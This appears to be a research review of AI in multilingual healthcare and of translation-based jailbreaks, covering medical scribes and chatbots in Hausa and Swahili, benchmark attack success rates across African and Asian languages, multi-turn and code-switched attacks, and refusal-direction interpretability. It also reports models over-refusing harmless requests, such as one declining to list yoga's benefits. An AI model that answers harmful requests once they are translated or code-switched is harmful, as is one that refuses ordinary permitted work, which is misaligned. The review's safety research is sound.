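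Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether AI scribes copy interpreters' errors into their notes. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, with the interpreter making 20 deliberate errors in total. In August 2025, the researchers played recordings of the visits to two commercial scribes. One copied 11 of the errors into its notes (55%) and the other copied 12 (60%).

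| Type of error | Number in the scripts | Copied by scribe A | Copied by scribe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 9 | 67% | 78% |
| Substitution | 7 | 57% | 57% |
| Addition | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| In the patient's speech | 10 | 80% | 100% |
| In the clinician's speech | 10 | 30% | 20% |

The scribes recorded the patient's speech far less accurately than the clinician's, probably because they relied mainly on the English speech. The clinician's questions and instructions were originally in English, while the patient's answers were in English only in the interpreter's faulty version.

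A correct note can therefore hide a mistake. One script included the same Tylenol error that Nápoles and colleagues recorded, in which "every six hours" became "every four". Both scribes wrote "every six hours", and the researchers rightly counted this as an error that did not spread. But the patient still heard "every four", and a doctor who later read the notes would have no reason to suspect it.

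The scribes sometimes turned an omission into a false statement. In one visit, the clinician asked whether the patient had noticed black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. In another visit, the patient said they did not hear well, the interpreter left this out, and one scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". Rabotin and colleagues counted these cases as copied errors. If they had counted them as the scribes' inventions, the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

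Scribe A also did better than the interpreter in two cases. The interpreter left out a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, but scribe A recovered both from the parent's Spanish. The other scribe missed them. The test covered only Spanish, so it is unclear whether either program could do this in a lower-resource language.

Errors can also spread from machine to person. In the pilot study *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (2025), interpreters worked with automatic captions of the speech they were interpreting. When the captions missed the word "oedema", an interpreter said "allergies" instead.

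### When the model gives the advice

A chatbot that advises patients has to understand the question, know the medicine and write a clear answer in the patient's language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. One question came from a patient who felt well after two months of tuberculosis treatment and wanted to stop. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early encourages drug resistance.

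Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the models' answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial answer, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible answer, and −1 for a harmful answer. Five small models that can run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A larger model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Two of the small models had extra medical training but did no better than the others in Hausa.

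Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with the small models, not with Hausa, but they have little evidence from the larger model. The study scored 128 answers. Five small models answering 12 questions in two languages would account for 120 of them, so the larger model seems to have contributed only eight. Some of its answers were lost to service errors.

*HealMed* (2026) supports the same conclusion with far more data. It tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, after two medical experts had checked each translation. On questions with fixed answers, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. But the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored at most 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as a group than in the higher-resource languages. A patient's risk therefore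 depends heavily on which model they can get, and people with slow or costly internet access may have to use a small one.

The share of Hausa answers that were harmful is less certain. Gabriel and colleagues first classed 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers as harmful. But the two raters barely agreed on harm (a kappa of 0.22), mainly because only one of them counted garbled or evasive answers to emergencies. After the researchers settled on a rule, the Hausa figure fell to 25%.

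In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, described two common poisons as good for human health. One was *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide. The other was *shinkafar bera* (literally "mouse's rice"), a rat poison that contains aluminium phosphide. Inuwa-Dutse asked 61 people about the two products. Sixty said they were toxic, and one had not heard of them.

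The answers suggest that the model misinterpreted the names, though Inuwa-Dutse blames a lack of safety training in Hausa. The model described *fiya-fiya* as the leaf of the moringa tree, which people do eat, and *shinkafar bera* as a kind of locust, whose nutritional content it listed. A model trained to refuse questions about eating poison would still answer these questions if it took the names to mean a leaf and an insect.

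The model also gave planting seasons for *taliya*, which is spaghetti, and for *alkaki*, a local cake. These answers would seem absurd to an English speaker, but the model made the same kind of mistake with the rat poison. In both cases, it did not flag an unfamiliar word and wrote fluently about something else.

Inuwa-Dutse was looking for failures. The questions were worded as if the products had health benefits, and some conversations led up to the final request in stages. The results show that the model can make these errors, but not how often it would make them with an ordinary user.

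Evidence from higher-resource languages is less clear. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, three chatbots answered questions from people with diabetes about taking medicine while fasting. In Arabic, 13.8% of answers were harmful or contradicted the guidelines, compared with 8.0% in English, though ChatGPT gave more such answers in English. Overall safety scores did not differ significantly between the two languages.

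A chatbot with a narrow task can do well even in lower-resource languages. *AFP assistant* describes a polio chatbot that looks up relevant documents before it answers. The chatbot scored 0.89 in Amharic, 0.87 in Afaan Oromo and 0.92 in English. Its developers knew in advance which subjects people would ask about, whereas the developers of a general chatbot don't.

### Matching the five categories

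Flores's categories fit machine translation quite well, because the result can still be compared with an original. A model that gives advice has no original to reproduce, so researchers need another standard. Gabriel and colleagues wrote down the point that each answer had to include and the statements it must not contain. Under that standard, an omission occurs when an answer leaves out the required point, such as an instruction to go to the hospital at once.

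Editorialization is the hardest category to match, because a translation app does not normally comment on what it translates. The closest example comes from *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, in which chatbots answering in Traditional Chinese recommended adding unverified therapies to the patient's treatment. Their English answers instead suggested services that did not suit the local setting.

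| Interpreter's error | Machine that translates or takes notes | Model that advises |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An asthma plan without the instruction to take rescue medicine (Martos and colleagues) | An evasive answer to an emergency, with no advice to seek urgent care (Gabriel and colleagues) |
| Addition | A symptom that the patient "denied" but nobody had asked them about (Rabotin and colleagues) | A planting season for spaghetti (Inuwa-Dutse) |
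| Substitution | "Traffic jam" for a blocked nose (Brandenberger and colleagues) | A rat poison described as an edible insect (Inuwa-Dutse) |
| Editorialization | No clear example | Unverified cancer therapies, recommended only in Chinese (*Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*) |
| False fluency | An unintelligible word for "limping" (Martos and colleagues) | Wrong medical terms in Swahili and Zulu (*HealMed*) |

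False fluency made up only 16% of interpreters' errors in Flores's 2003 study, but it is a major category of error for models in lower-resource languages. In *HealMed*, ten models wrote free answers, and 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms. These figures are approximate because another language model scored the answers. *HealMed* compared that model's scores with medical experts' scores only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese the two hardly agreed.

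Some of the models' language errors have no real human equivalent. A Hausa interpreter may use a wrong word but will not switch to Swahili without noticing. In the Hausa study, a small Llama model answered a substantial minority of the questions in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family and is spoken on the other side of Africa. *HealMed* classed 17% of Swahili answers and 31% of Zulu answers as being in the wrong language or in a mixture of languages.

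People may also classify the same output differently. Mandarin and Urdu had no ready word for the crackles or wheezes a doctor hears in a child's chest, so Google Translate imitated the sounds aloud. Someone coding the errors could call this a substitution or false fluency, while a parent might just think the phone was broken.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An interpreter who misunderstands a patient passes the mistake to a doctor, who may find it odd and ask again, whereas a chatbot reasons directly from the misunderstanding. Nápoles and colleagues counted it as an error when an interpreter answered a question in someone else's place, but a chatbot is supposed to answer the question.

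Separating the two tasks again seems to help. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, 12 open medical models lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on patients' own accounts. The loss appeared in every model and did not shrink with size. Changing the instructions made little difference, but first rewriting the account as a clinical summary halved the loss. Forcing the account into a fixed form made accuracy worse because it discarded information. All the models were working in English, so a patient who writes in Hausa presumably faces this loss on top of the loss caused by the language.

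A model can also refuse, though this rarely happens with ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o declined to answer 1.5% of the open questions in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English, and the newer GPT-5.4 declined none in any of the three languages. Translation can trigger a refusal too. Anyaegbuna and colleagues report that a content filter blocked two of Kimi K2's medical translations, probably because of words for body parts or diseases. A hospital interpreter would be expected to translate such words.

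More often, models make the opposite error and answer when the patient would be better off with no answer. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) told 13 models to say they were unsure whenever they did not know the answer to a medical question. All 13 did this least often in the lower-resource languages (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali). One small model, Phi-4-mini, scored 90.7% on this test in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 24.5% in the lower-resource group.

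A refusal can also do harm. Gemma 2, one of the small models in the Hausa study, often declined to answer. The researchers counted this as harmful when the question described an emergency, such as a child with malaria who could not drink. For other questions, a patient who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. The review *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* cites research with clinicians which concluded that no translation is often better than a wrong one.

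People can correct an error only if they notice it. In a clinic, a puzzled look or a strange answer may reveal one, although patients often say yes to a doctor they have not understood. The same review mentions a patient who seemed to follow a doctor's explanation but later admitted to a nurse that they had doubts. *Beyond translation*, another review, reports that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about mistakes.

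Someone using a chatbot at home has no one else to check its answers, so whether they catch an error depends on what they already know. Nearly everyone in Inuwa-Dutse's survey would have recognized the advice about rat poison as nonsense, because the product is familiar in northern Nigeria. A patient who asks whether to stop taking tuberculosis tablets after two months has no such knowledge and could not tell a fluent wrong answer in Hausa from a right one.

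## Does translating a harmful request still get past safeguards?

In 2023, GPT-4 answered about half of a standard set of harmful requests after researchers machine-translated them into Zulu. In a large 2026 test, the strongest models answered only a few percent of translated requests, but one smaller model answered about a third. Published success rates range from under 1% to 79%, partly because the models differ and researchers count success differently.

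### The early findings

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the requests in English, but to 79% when the results for four low-resource languages were combined.

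The combined figure of about 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. Four independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so the combined figure is roughly what we would expect from having four tries.

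The effect of language was still large. Yong and colleagues got 22% when they combined four medium-resource languages in the same way, and 11% with four high-resource languages. All three groups had the same number of tries.

GPT-4 also often misinterpreted requests. About two-thirds of its answers in Hmong and Guarani were neither harmful nor refusals. Sometimes it translated the request into English, and in one case it interpreted "script" in a request about computer hacking as the script of a play. Its harmful answers in these languages were less detailed than those it gave to a well-known English jailbreak.

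At about the same time, Deng and colleagues tested 315 requests, which native speakers translated into nine languages. When they sent the models the requests with nothing added, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, the figures were 4.3% and 14.9%. These results are the source of the common claim that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to get harmful content.

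ChatGPT's higher unsafe rate in low-resource languages depends heavily on Bengali, where the rate was 28.3%. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, average about 8%, which is below the 11.3% for medium-resource languages. GPT-4 still shows a gap without Bengali, averaging about 9% in Swahili and Javanese compared with 4.1% in medium-resource languages.

The gap between the 10% rate and the 53% rate in Zulu comes mostly from which languages each team put in its low-resource group. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 and got similar rates in Bengali, 13.3% for Yong and colleagues and 12.7% for Deng and colleagues. Bengali is the only language in Deng's low-resource group that both teams tested, and Yong's team classed it as medium-resource.

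In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated harmful requests and found that GPT-4's answers in low-resource languages were both more harmful and less relevant. According to the paper's summary, 35% of answers in low-resource languages were harmful and about 80% were relevant, compared with 1% and almost 100% in high-resource languages. Its table of nine low-resource languages gives slightly different averages, about 30% harmful and 74% relevant.

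The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages appeared mostly during safety training, which helped more in high-resource languages. Before that training, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups (77% in high-resource languages and 80% in low-resource ones). In the version that Meta had trained to be a safe chatbot, the rates were 36% and 57%. When the researchers did their own training with examples translated into ten languages, the rates were 57% and 71%.

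### Single requests and longer conversations

By 2026, translating a harmful request had become a much less effective way past safeguards. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated requests from Deng's set into Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. They kept the 47 that translated best and tried them on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six).

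Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language clearly affected how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. A test with 47 requests can easily miss a modest effect, so the result is weak evidence that language makes no difference to harm. The models were also old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

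The improvement since 2023 is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares its results with the 83.5% rate of harmful responses that Deng's team found for ChatGPT in Swahili. But Deng's figures for plain requests imply a rate of at most 16.5%, so the 83.5% must come from the other half of the study, which added an English jailbreak to each request. The fair comparison is between at most 16.5% in 2023 and less than 10% for most of the newer models.

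Conversations of several turns were far better at getting past safeguards. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations that had already drawn harmful answers from a model in English, translated them by machine and replayed them to all seven models. Native speakers then held the conversations live with three of the models, correcting the translation and responding to what the model wrote. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in a harmful answer.

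| Language | Replayed conversation | Live speaker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

In the replayed conversations, attacks succeeded most often in English and least often in Zulu and Xhosa, the two languages with the least text on the web. The models produced more gibberish in Zulu and Xhosa, and the attack success rate rose with translation quality (a correlation of about 0.9). The paper concludes that translation quality is the critical factor, and that bad translations rather than better safeguards kept the Zulu and Xhosa rates down.

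This is plausible, but the live conversations don't prove it. English had no translation to correct, yet its rate rose by more than those of Zulu and Xhosa. The live speakers' ability to adapt to the model's replies seems to explain the gain at least as well as better wording does. They also had easier targets, because they didn't talk to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which resisted best in the replayed conversations. The percentages for the replayed conversations match averages over all seven models, including Haiku. A correlation as high as 0.9 probably compares the averages of a few languages, so it rests on very few data points. Swahili's result comes from a single speaker.

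### Seven African languages

The fullest recent test is *TukaBench*, in which Akinode and colleagues used three sets of harmful requests, 543 in all. The first set has 100 requests translated directly from JailbreakBench, a public English test, keeping their Western settings. The second adapts the same 100 requests to African settings. The third has 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English about harms familiar to them. Native speakers corrected the machine translations into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa.

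Across 16 models and all three sets, the average rate of harmful answers was barely higher in the African languages (17.2%) than in English (15.8%). The main change was that models refused less often and deflected more. Ten models gave more harmful answers in the African languages and six gave fewer.

Separating the three sets gives a very different result from these averages, which suggest that translation hardly matters. We can separate them for nine of the models. The next table averages those nine models' results over six African languages, leaving out Xhosa because one model has no results for it.

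| Set of requests | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translations | 5.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Written in Nigeria | 22.5% | 20.0% | 7.7% | 22.9% |

When requests were translated directly, so that only the language changed, the models were more than two and a half times as likely to give a harmful answer in an African language as in English. Deng and colleagues found a similar ratio in 2023. In the other two sets, the English requests got many more harmful answers than those in the direct set, so there was little or no gap between languages. The overall average therefore combines a large effect of language in one set with almost none in the others.

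The size of the effect also depends on the model. The table below covers only the direct translations. Each percentage for a single language is based on 100 requests, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model | English | African average | Worst of the six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 58% (Yoruba) |
| Grok-3 | 26% | 30% | 37% (Hausa) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 19% | 29% (Chichewa) |
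| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 18% | 30% (Yoruba) |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 16% | 22% (Amharic) |
| Grok-4.3 | 10% | 9% | 16% (Yoruba) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 7% | 14% (Igbo) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 7% (Igbo and Yoruba) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 8% (Yoruba) |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from the same company and look equally safe when tested in English. In Yoruba, however, Haiku answered 58 of the 100 requests and Opus answered 7. DeepSeek-3.2 refused all 100 requests in English but answered 30 in Yoruba.

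Language has almost no effect on Grok-3's safety because the model is already unsafe in English. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model's safeguards either work or fail in all of them.

GPT-5.2 has the best results in the table, but it may refuse too readily. Akinode and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these in English and between 45% and 68% in the African languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46% in English. Mislabelled answers may account for some of these refusals, because the rates are so high. Deflections of harmless requests rose consistently in the African languages, but refusals did not. GPT-4o deflected 13% of the harmless requests in English and 40% in Yoruba, so some of its confusion is unrelated to whether a request is harmful.

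### Is it the language or the request?

Akinode and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded requests, which use local names, institutions and situations, get past safeguards more often than translations of Western ones. In the African languages, adapting the requests this way raised the average rate of harmful answers from 15.3% to 20.5%. The effect was bigger in English, where the average rose from 5.8% to 17.0% and GPT-4o's rate rose from 3% to 23%.

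The language and the model were the same for those two English figures, so the difference must come from the content of the requests. Including deflections still doesn't support the argument, because harmful and deflected answers together rose by about 16 points in English and 15 points in the African languages.

Akinode and colleagues say that the adapted requests are usually richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them. In one case, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams. A worried parent or a journalist might ask the second question, so a model has better reasons to answer it. Some of the extra answers counted as harmful may therefore be reasonable answers to milder questions.

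Before translating the requests from Nigeria, the researchers removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The remaining requests were harder for at least one model to recognize as harmful in English, which would raise the rate of harmful answers in English and shrink any gap with other languages. This may be why the nine models gave slightly fewer harmful answers to this set in the African languages than in English.

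Local tests are still useful because people in Lagos or Kampala ask about their own institutions, and a test made of Western requests won't show how a model responds to those questions. But we can't tell from these results whether a local setting weakens a safeguard or whether the new requests were less obviously harmful. To find out, researchers would need pairs of requests that differ only in their names and places.

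### When speakers mix in English

Many bilingual people mix English into their sentences, which linguists call code-switching. Akinode and colleagues made code-switched versions of the 343 Nigerian requests for six of the languages. A model drafted them, and a bilingual speaker of each language rewrote any that sounded unnatural.

Mixing English words into the request helped most models understand it. Of the 12 models with complete results, ten deflected less often when the request was mixed, with GPT-4o's deflection rate falling from about 22% to 13%. Better understanding did not usually lead to more harmful answers. In 11 of the 12 models, the average rate of harmful answers changed by less than four percentage points, and in most of them it fell.

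Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the requests in the African languages but 26.8% of the mixed-language ones, while its deflections fell from about 60% to 9%. It would have seemed the safest model in the group if judged only by its harmful answers in the single-language test.

Gemini deflected 21.9% of requests even when they were entirely in English, so difficulty understanding requests that contained no English probably does not explain all of its deflections. Many may have had another cause, such as answers that ended before they reached the point. Whatever the cause, Gemini's low rate of harmful answers was not due to refusals, and a small, ordinary change in wording was enough to remove the protection.

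### How far can we trust the labels?

Having people read thousands of answers in seven languages is expensive, so most studies use another model to judge them. *TukaBench* used GPT-4.1. To check its judgments, three native speakers of each of six languages labelled the answers that five models gave to the same 50 requests. The table gives the native speakers' majority verdict and how often GPT-4.1 agreed with it.

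| Language | Refused | Complied | Deflected | GPT-4.1 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

The judge did worst in the languages where models deflected most. Off-topic answers are hard to classify, even for people. In Amharic, the three speakers chose three different labels for 36 of the 250 answers. Using a stronger judge helped only a little. Overall agreement was 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 65.1% for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Claude did better than GPT-4.1 in Amharic but worse in Swahili.

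The disagreement matters more because the judge probably mistakes harmful answers for safe ones more often than the reverse. Native speakers labelled 34% of GPT-5.2's answers in Hausa as harmful. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the rate was between 4% and 10%, depending on the set of requests. The 50 requests are only a sample, but Akinode and colleagues describe it as representative, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference.

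For the other four models too, native speakers found a higher share of harmful answers in their sample than GPT-4.1 found overall. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 misses harmful answers in these languages and labels many of them as refusals. If so, the 17.2% average is too low, and so is the few percent that GPT-5.2 appears to answer. Nobody made the same check in English, so we can't say how much wider the true gap between languages is.

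The danger was greatest in Hausa, which models seem to have understood well enough to answer in but had not learned to refuse in reliably. They deflected about as rarely in Hausa as in Swahili, which suggests they understood the two languages about equally well, but they refused 43% of the Hausa requests and 62% of the Swahili ones. In Amharic and Igbo, models were confused far more often and gave the fewest harmful answers.

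### Other languages and newer models

In research outside Africa, the results vary by model. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. They found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave few harmful answers in any language, while small open models were much less safe in lower-resource languages. On HarmBench, a set of 200 requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to between 3% and 8% of requests, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to between 1.5% and 6%. A small Llama model's rate was 6% in English and 54% in Bengali. A Llama model almost nine times as large still had rates of 13.5% in English and 49.5% in Telugu, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

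*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that language had no consistent effect on whether they completed harmful tasks. Over repeated attempts, Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in Urdu than in English, and Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of six languages.

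Talokar and colleagues used harmless tasks to check whether agents in Urdu or Telugu were willing to do harm but unable to. All three models scored between 70% and 79% in every language, so they had enough skill to do the harmful tasks too. This strengthens the finding for Urdu and Telugu, but we can infer little from it about languages such as Yoruba, in which models have more trouble understanding requests.

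Companies have released newer models since these tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests at a high rate and was comparable to Opus 4.8 on safeguards overall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both reports describe overall performance, which can hide weak safeguards in a particular language. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of the original English requests and 20% of their direct translations into Yoruba.

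### Why the studies disagree

Researchers often use the same term for different calculations. Shen and colleagues exclude irrelevant answers and divide the number of harmful answers by the total of harmful and harmless ones. The other studies divide by all answers, including irrelevant ones. The choice makes little difference in English, where models rarely give irrelevant answers, but it can change the result greatly in a language where poor comprehension makes them common.

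Yong and colleagues labelled 28.9% of GPT-4's answers in Hmong harmful, 4.6% refusals and 66.5% unclear, and reported a success rate of 29%. Shen's method, which leaves out unclear answers, would give 86%. Both figures are correct. Someone trying to misuse GPT-4 in Hmong would have succeeded 29% of the time, but when GPT-4 understood a request well enough to give a clear answer, it refused only about 14% of the time.

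Whether we count the requests a model failed to understand can even reverse the conclusion about which languages are riskier. By Shen's measure, which leaves out irrelevant answers, the chatbot version of Llama 2 was more harmful in low-resource languages (57%) than in high-resource ones (36%). But only 37% of its answers in low-resource languages were relevant, compared with 91% in high-resource ones. As a share of all answers, about 21% were harmful in low-resource languages and 32% in high-resource ones.

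Atil and colleagues don't report how many answers were invalid, so we can't tell whether a low rate of harmful answers in their study comes from refusals or confusion. This matters most for the small models, since the Llama model that gave harmful answers to 54% of the Bengali requests may have misunderstood many of the rest.

Success rates rise further when a request counts as a success if it works in any of several languages. When Deng and colleagues counted this way across their three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate went from 10.2% to 22.9%, and with all nine languages it reached 27.3%. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined person with a translation tool could achieve, but it is little help in estimating the risk to someone who speaks one language and asks once.

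Languages called "low-resource" also differ widely. Marx and Dunaiski put Xhosa at 0.0007% of the Common Crawl web archive, and Afrikaans and Swahili at about 0.0095% each. Yet models behaved almost the same in Afrikaans as in English, while their behavior in Swahili differed more. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch and English, which may help models understand it. The amount of text in a language is therefore at best a rough guide to how models will behave in it.

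The choice of requests may matter more than any of the factors above. Atil and colleagues and Akinode and colleagues both tested GPT-4o in English and Swahili, using five sets of requests between them. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Set of requests | Study | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Atil and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | Atil and colleagues | 4.0% | 5.5% |
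| JailbreakBench, direct translations | Akinode and colleagues | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| JailbreakBench, adapted to African settings | Akinode and colleagues | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Written in Nigeria | Akinode and colleagues | 23.6% | 27.7% |

GPT-4o's rate in Swahili rises from zero at the top of the table to almost 28% at the bottom, while the English and Swahili rates in any one row differ by at most six percentage points. The two studies used different judges, GPT-4o itself for the first two rows and GPT-4.1 for the rest, but that can't explain the jump from 9% to 24%, because both figures come from the same study.

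In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13.3% of AdvBench requests in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate in Bengali on the same 520 requests was 0.8%. Some of this drop is real progress, since GPT-4o also did fairly well on HarmBench. But AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models on similar requests. A model that refuses every AdvBench request in Swahili may still answer a new one that a Swahili speaker would actually write.

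## Why does a safeguard learned in English miss the same meaning in another language?

DeepSeek-3.2's answers in Yoruba showed that a model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when it understands the request well enough to answer it. Researchers have looked for the cause in the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations at the last token of a request reflect all the text up to that point, and the first word of the reply depends on them. In an open model, whose internal values the developer has published, outsiders can read and change the activations.

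Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these lists to find out what makes a chat model refuse. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same with a set of harmless requests.
3. Average the activations for each set.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

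The result is another list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing from a typical harmless request to a typical harmful one. This arrow is the refusal direction:

refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

A new request's projection measures how far the request lies along the arrow. We calculate it by multiplying each of the request's activations by the matching number in the arrow, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the arrow's length.

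Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), so the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is (4, 0). A new request in English has activations (4, 3), and its projection onto the arrow is (4 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 4, which is close to the harmful average of 5. The same request in Swahili has activations (2, 9), and its projection is 2. If the model refuses requests whose projection is above 3, it will refuse in English and comply in Swahili. The second activation changed far more than the first, but it doesn't affect the projection because the arrow's second number is 0.

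Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction in a model's activations controls refusals or only accompanies them. They computed a direction for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that changed refusals most while disturbing other behavior least. They erased it from the activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

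Describing refusal as a single arrow is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate arrows for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they pointed in different directions. It also found that steering a model with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### Two ways to miss a harmful request

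A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, and its activations resemble those for a harmless request. It may also detect the harm, but too weakly to reach the threshold for refusal.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, because it represents harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes markers that the chat software adds. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the input, they clustered by whether the model refused. When models were asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing their activations along the harm direction changed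 the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at no.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The model detected harm in its middle layers, where its activations carry the least information about the input language. A simple classifier could identify the language from the activations 99.6% of the time at the first layer, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18. The change that produces a refusal came in the late layers and was almost unrelated to the harm signal. The harm signal was stronger in English (37.4 on the study's scale) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25).

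Researchers disagree about whether models more often fail to represent harm in lower-resource languages or fail to act on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the model still represents the harm but doesn't act on it. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) argues that the representation does get worse in languages with less text, and that this becomes visible when the harmless requests used for comparison are hard to tell from the harmful ones. The choice of comparison matters because a classifier can separate a request about fraud from a request for a recipe by topic alone, but needs a finer distinction in meaning to separate the fraud request from a question about preventing fraud.

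Small models may miss the harm in a lower-resource language because they don't understand what the user is asking for. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested models' understanding by having them summarize the goal of each harmful request in English. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. The other models in the study recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages.

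### Four rewordings in 18 languages

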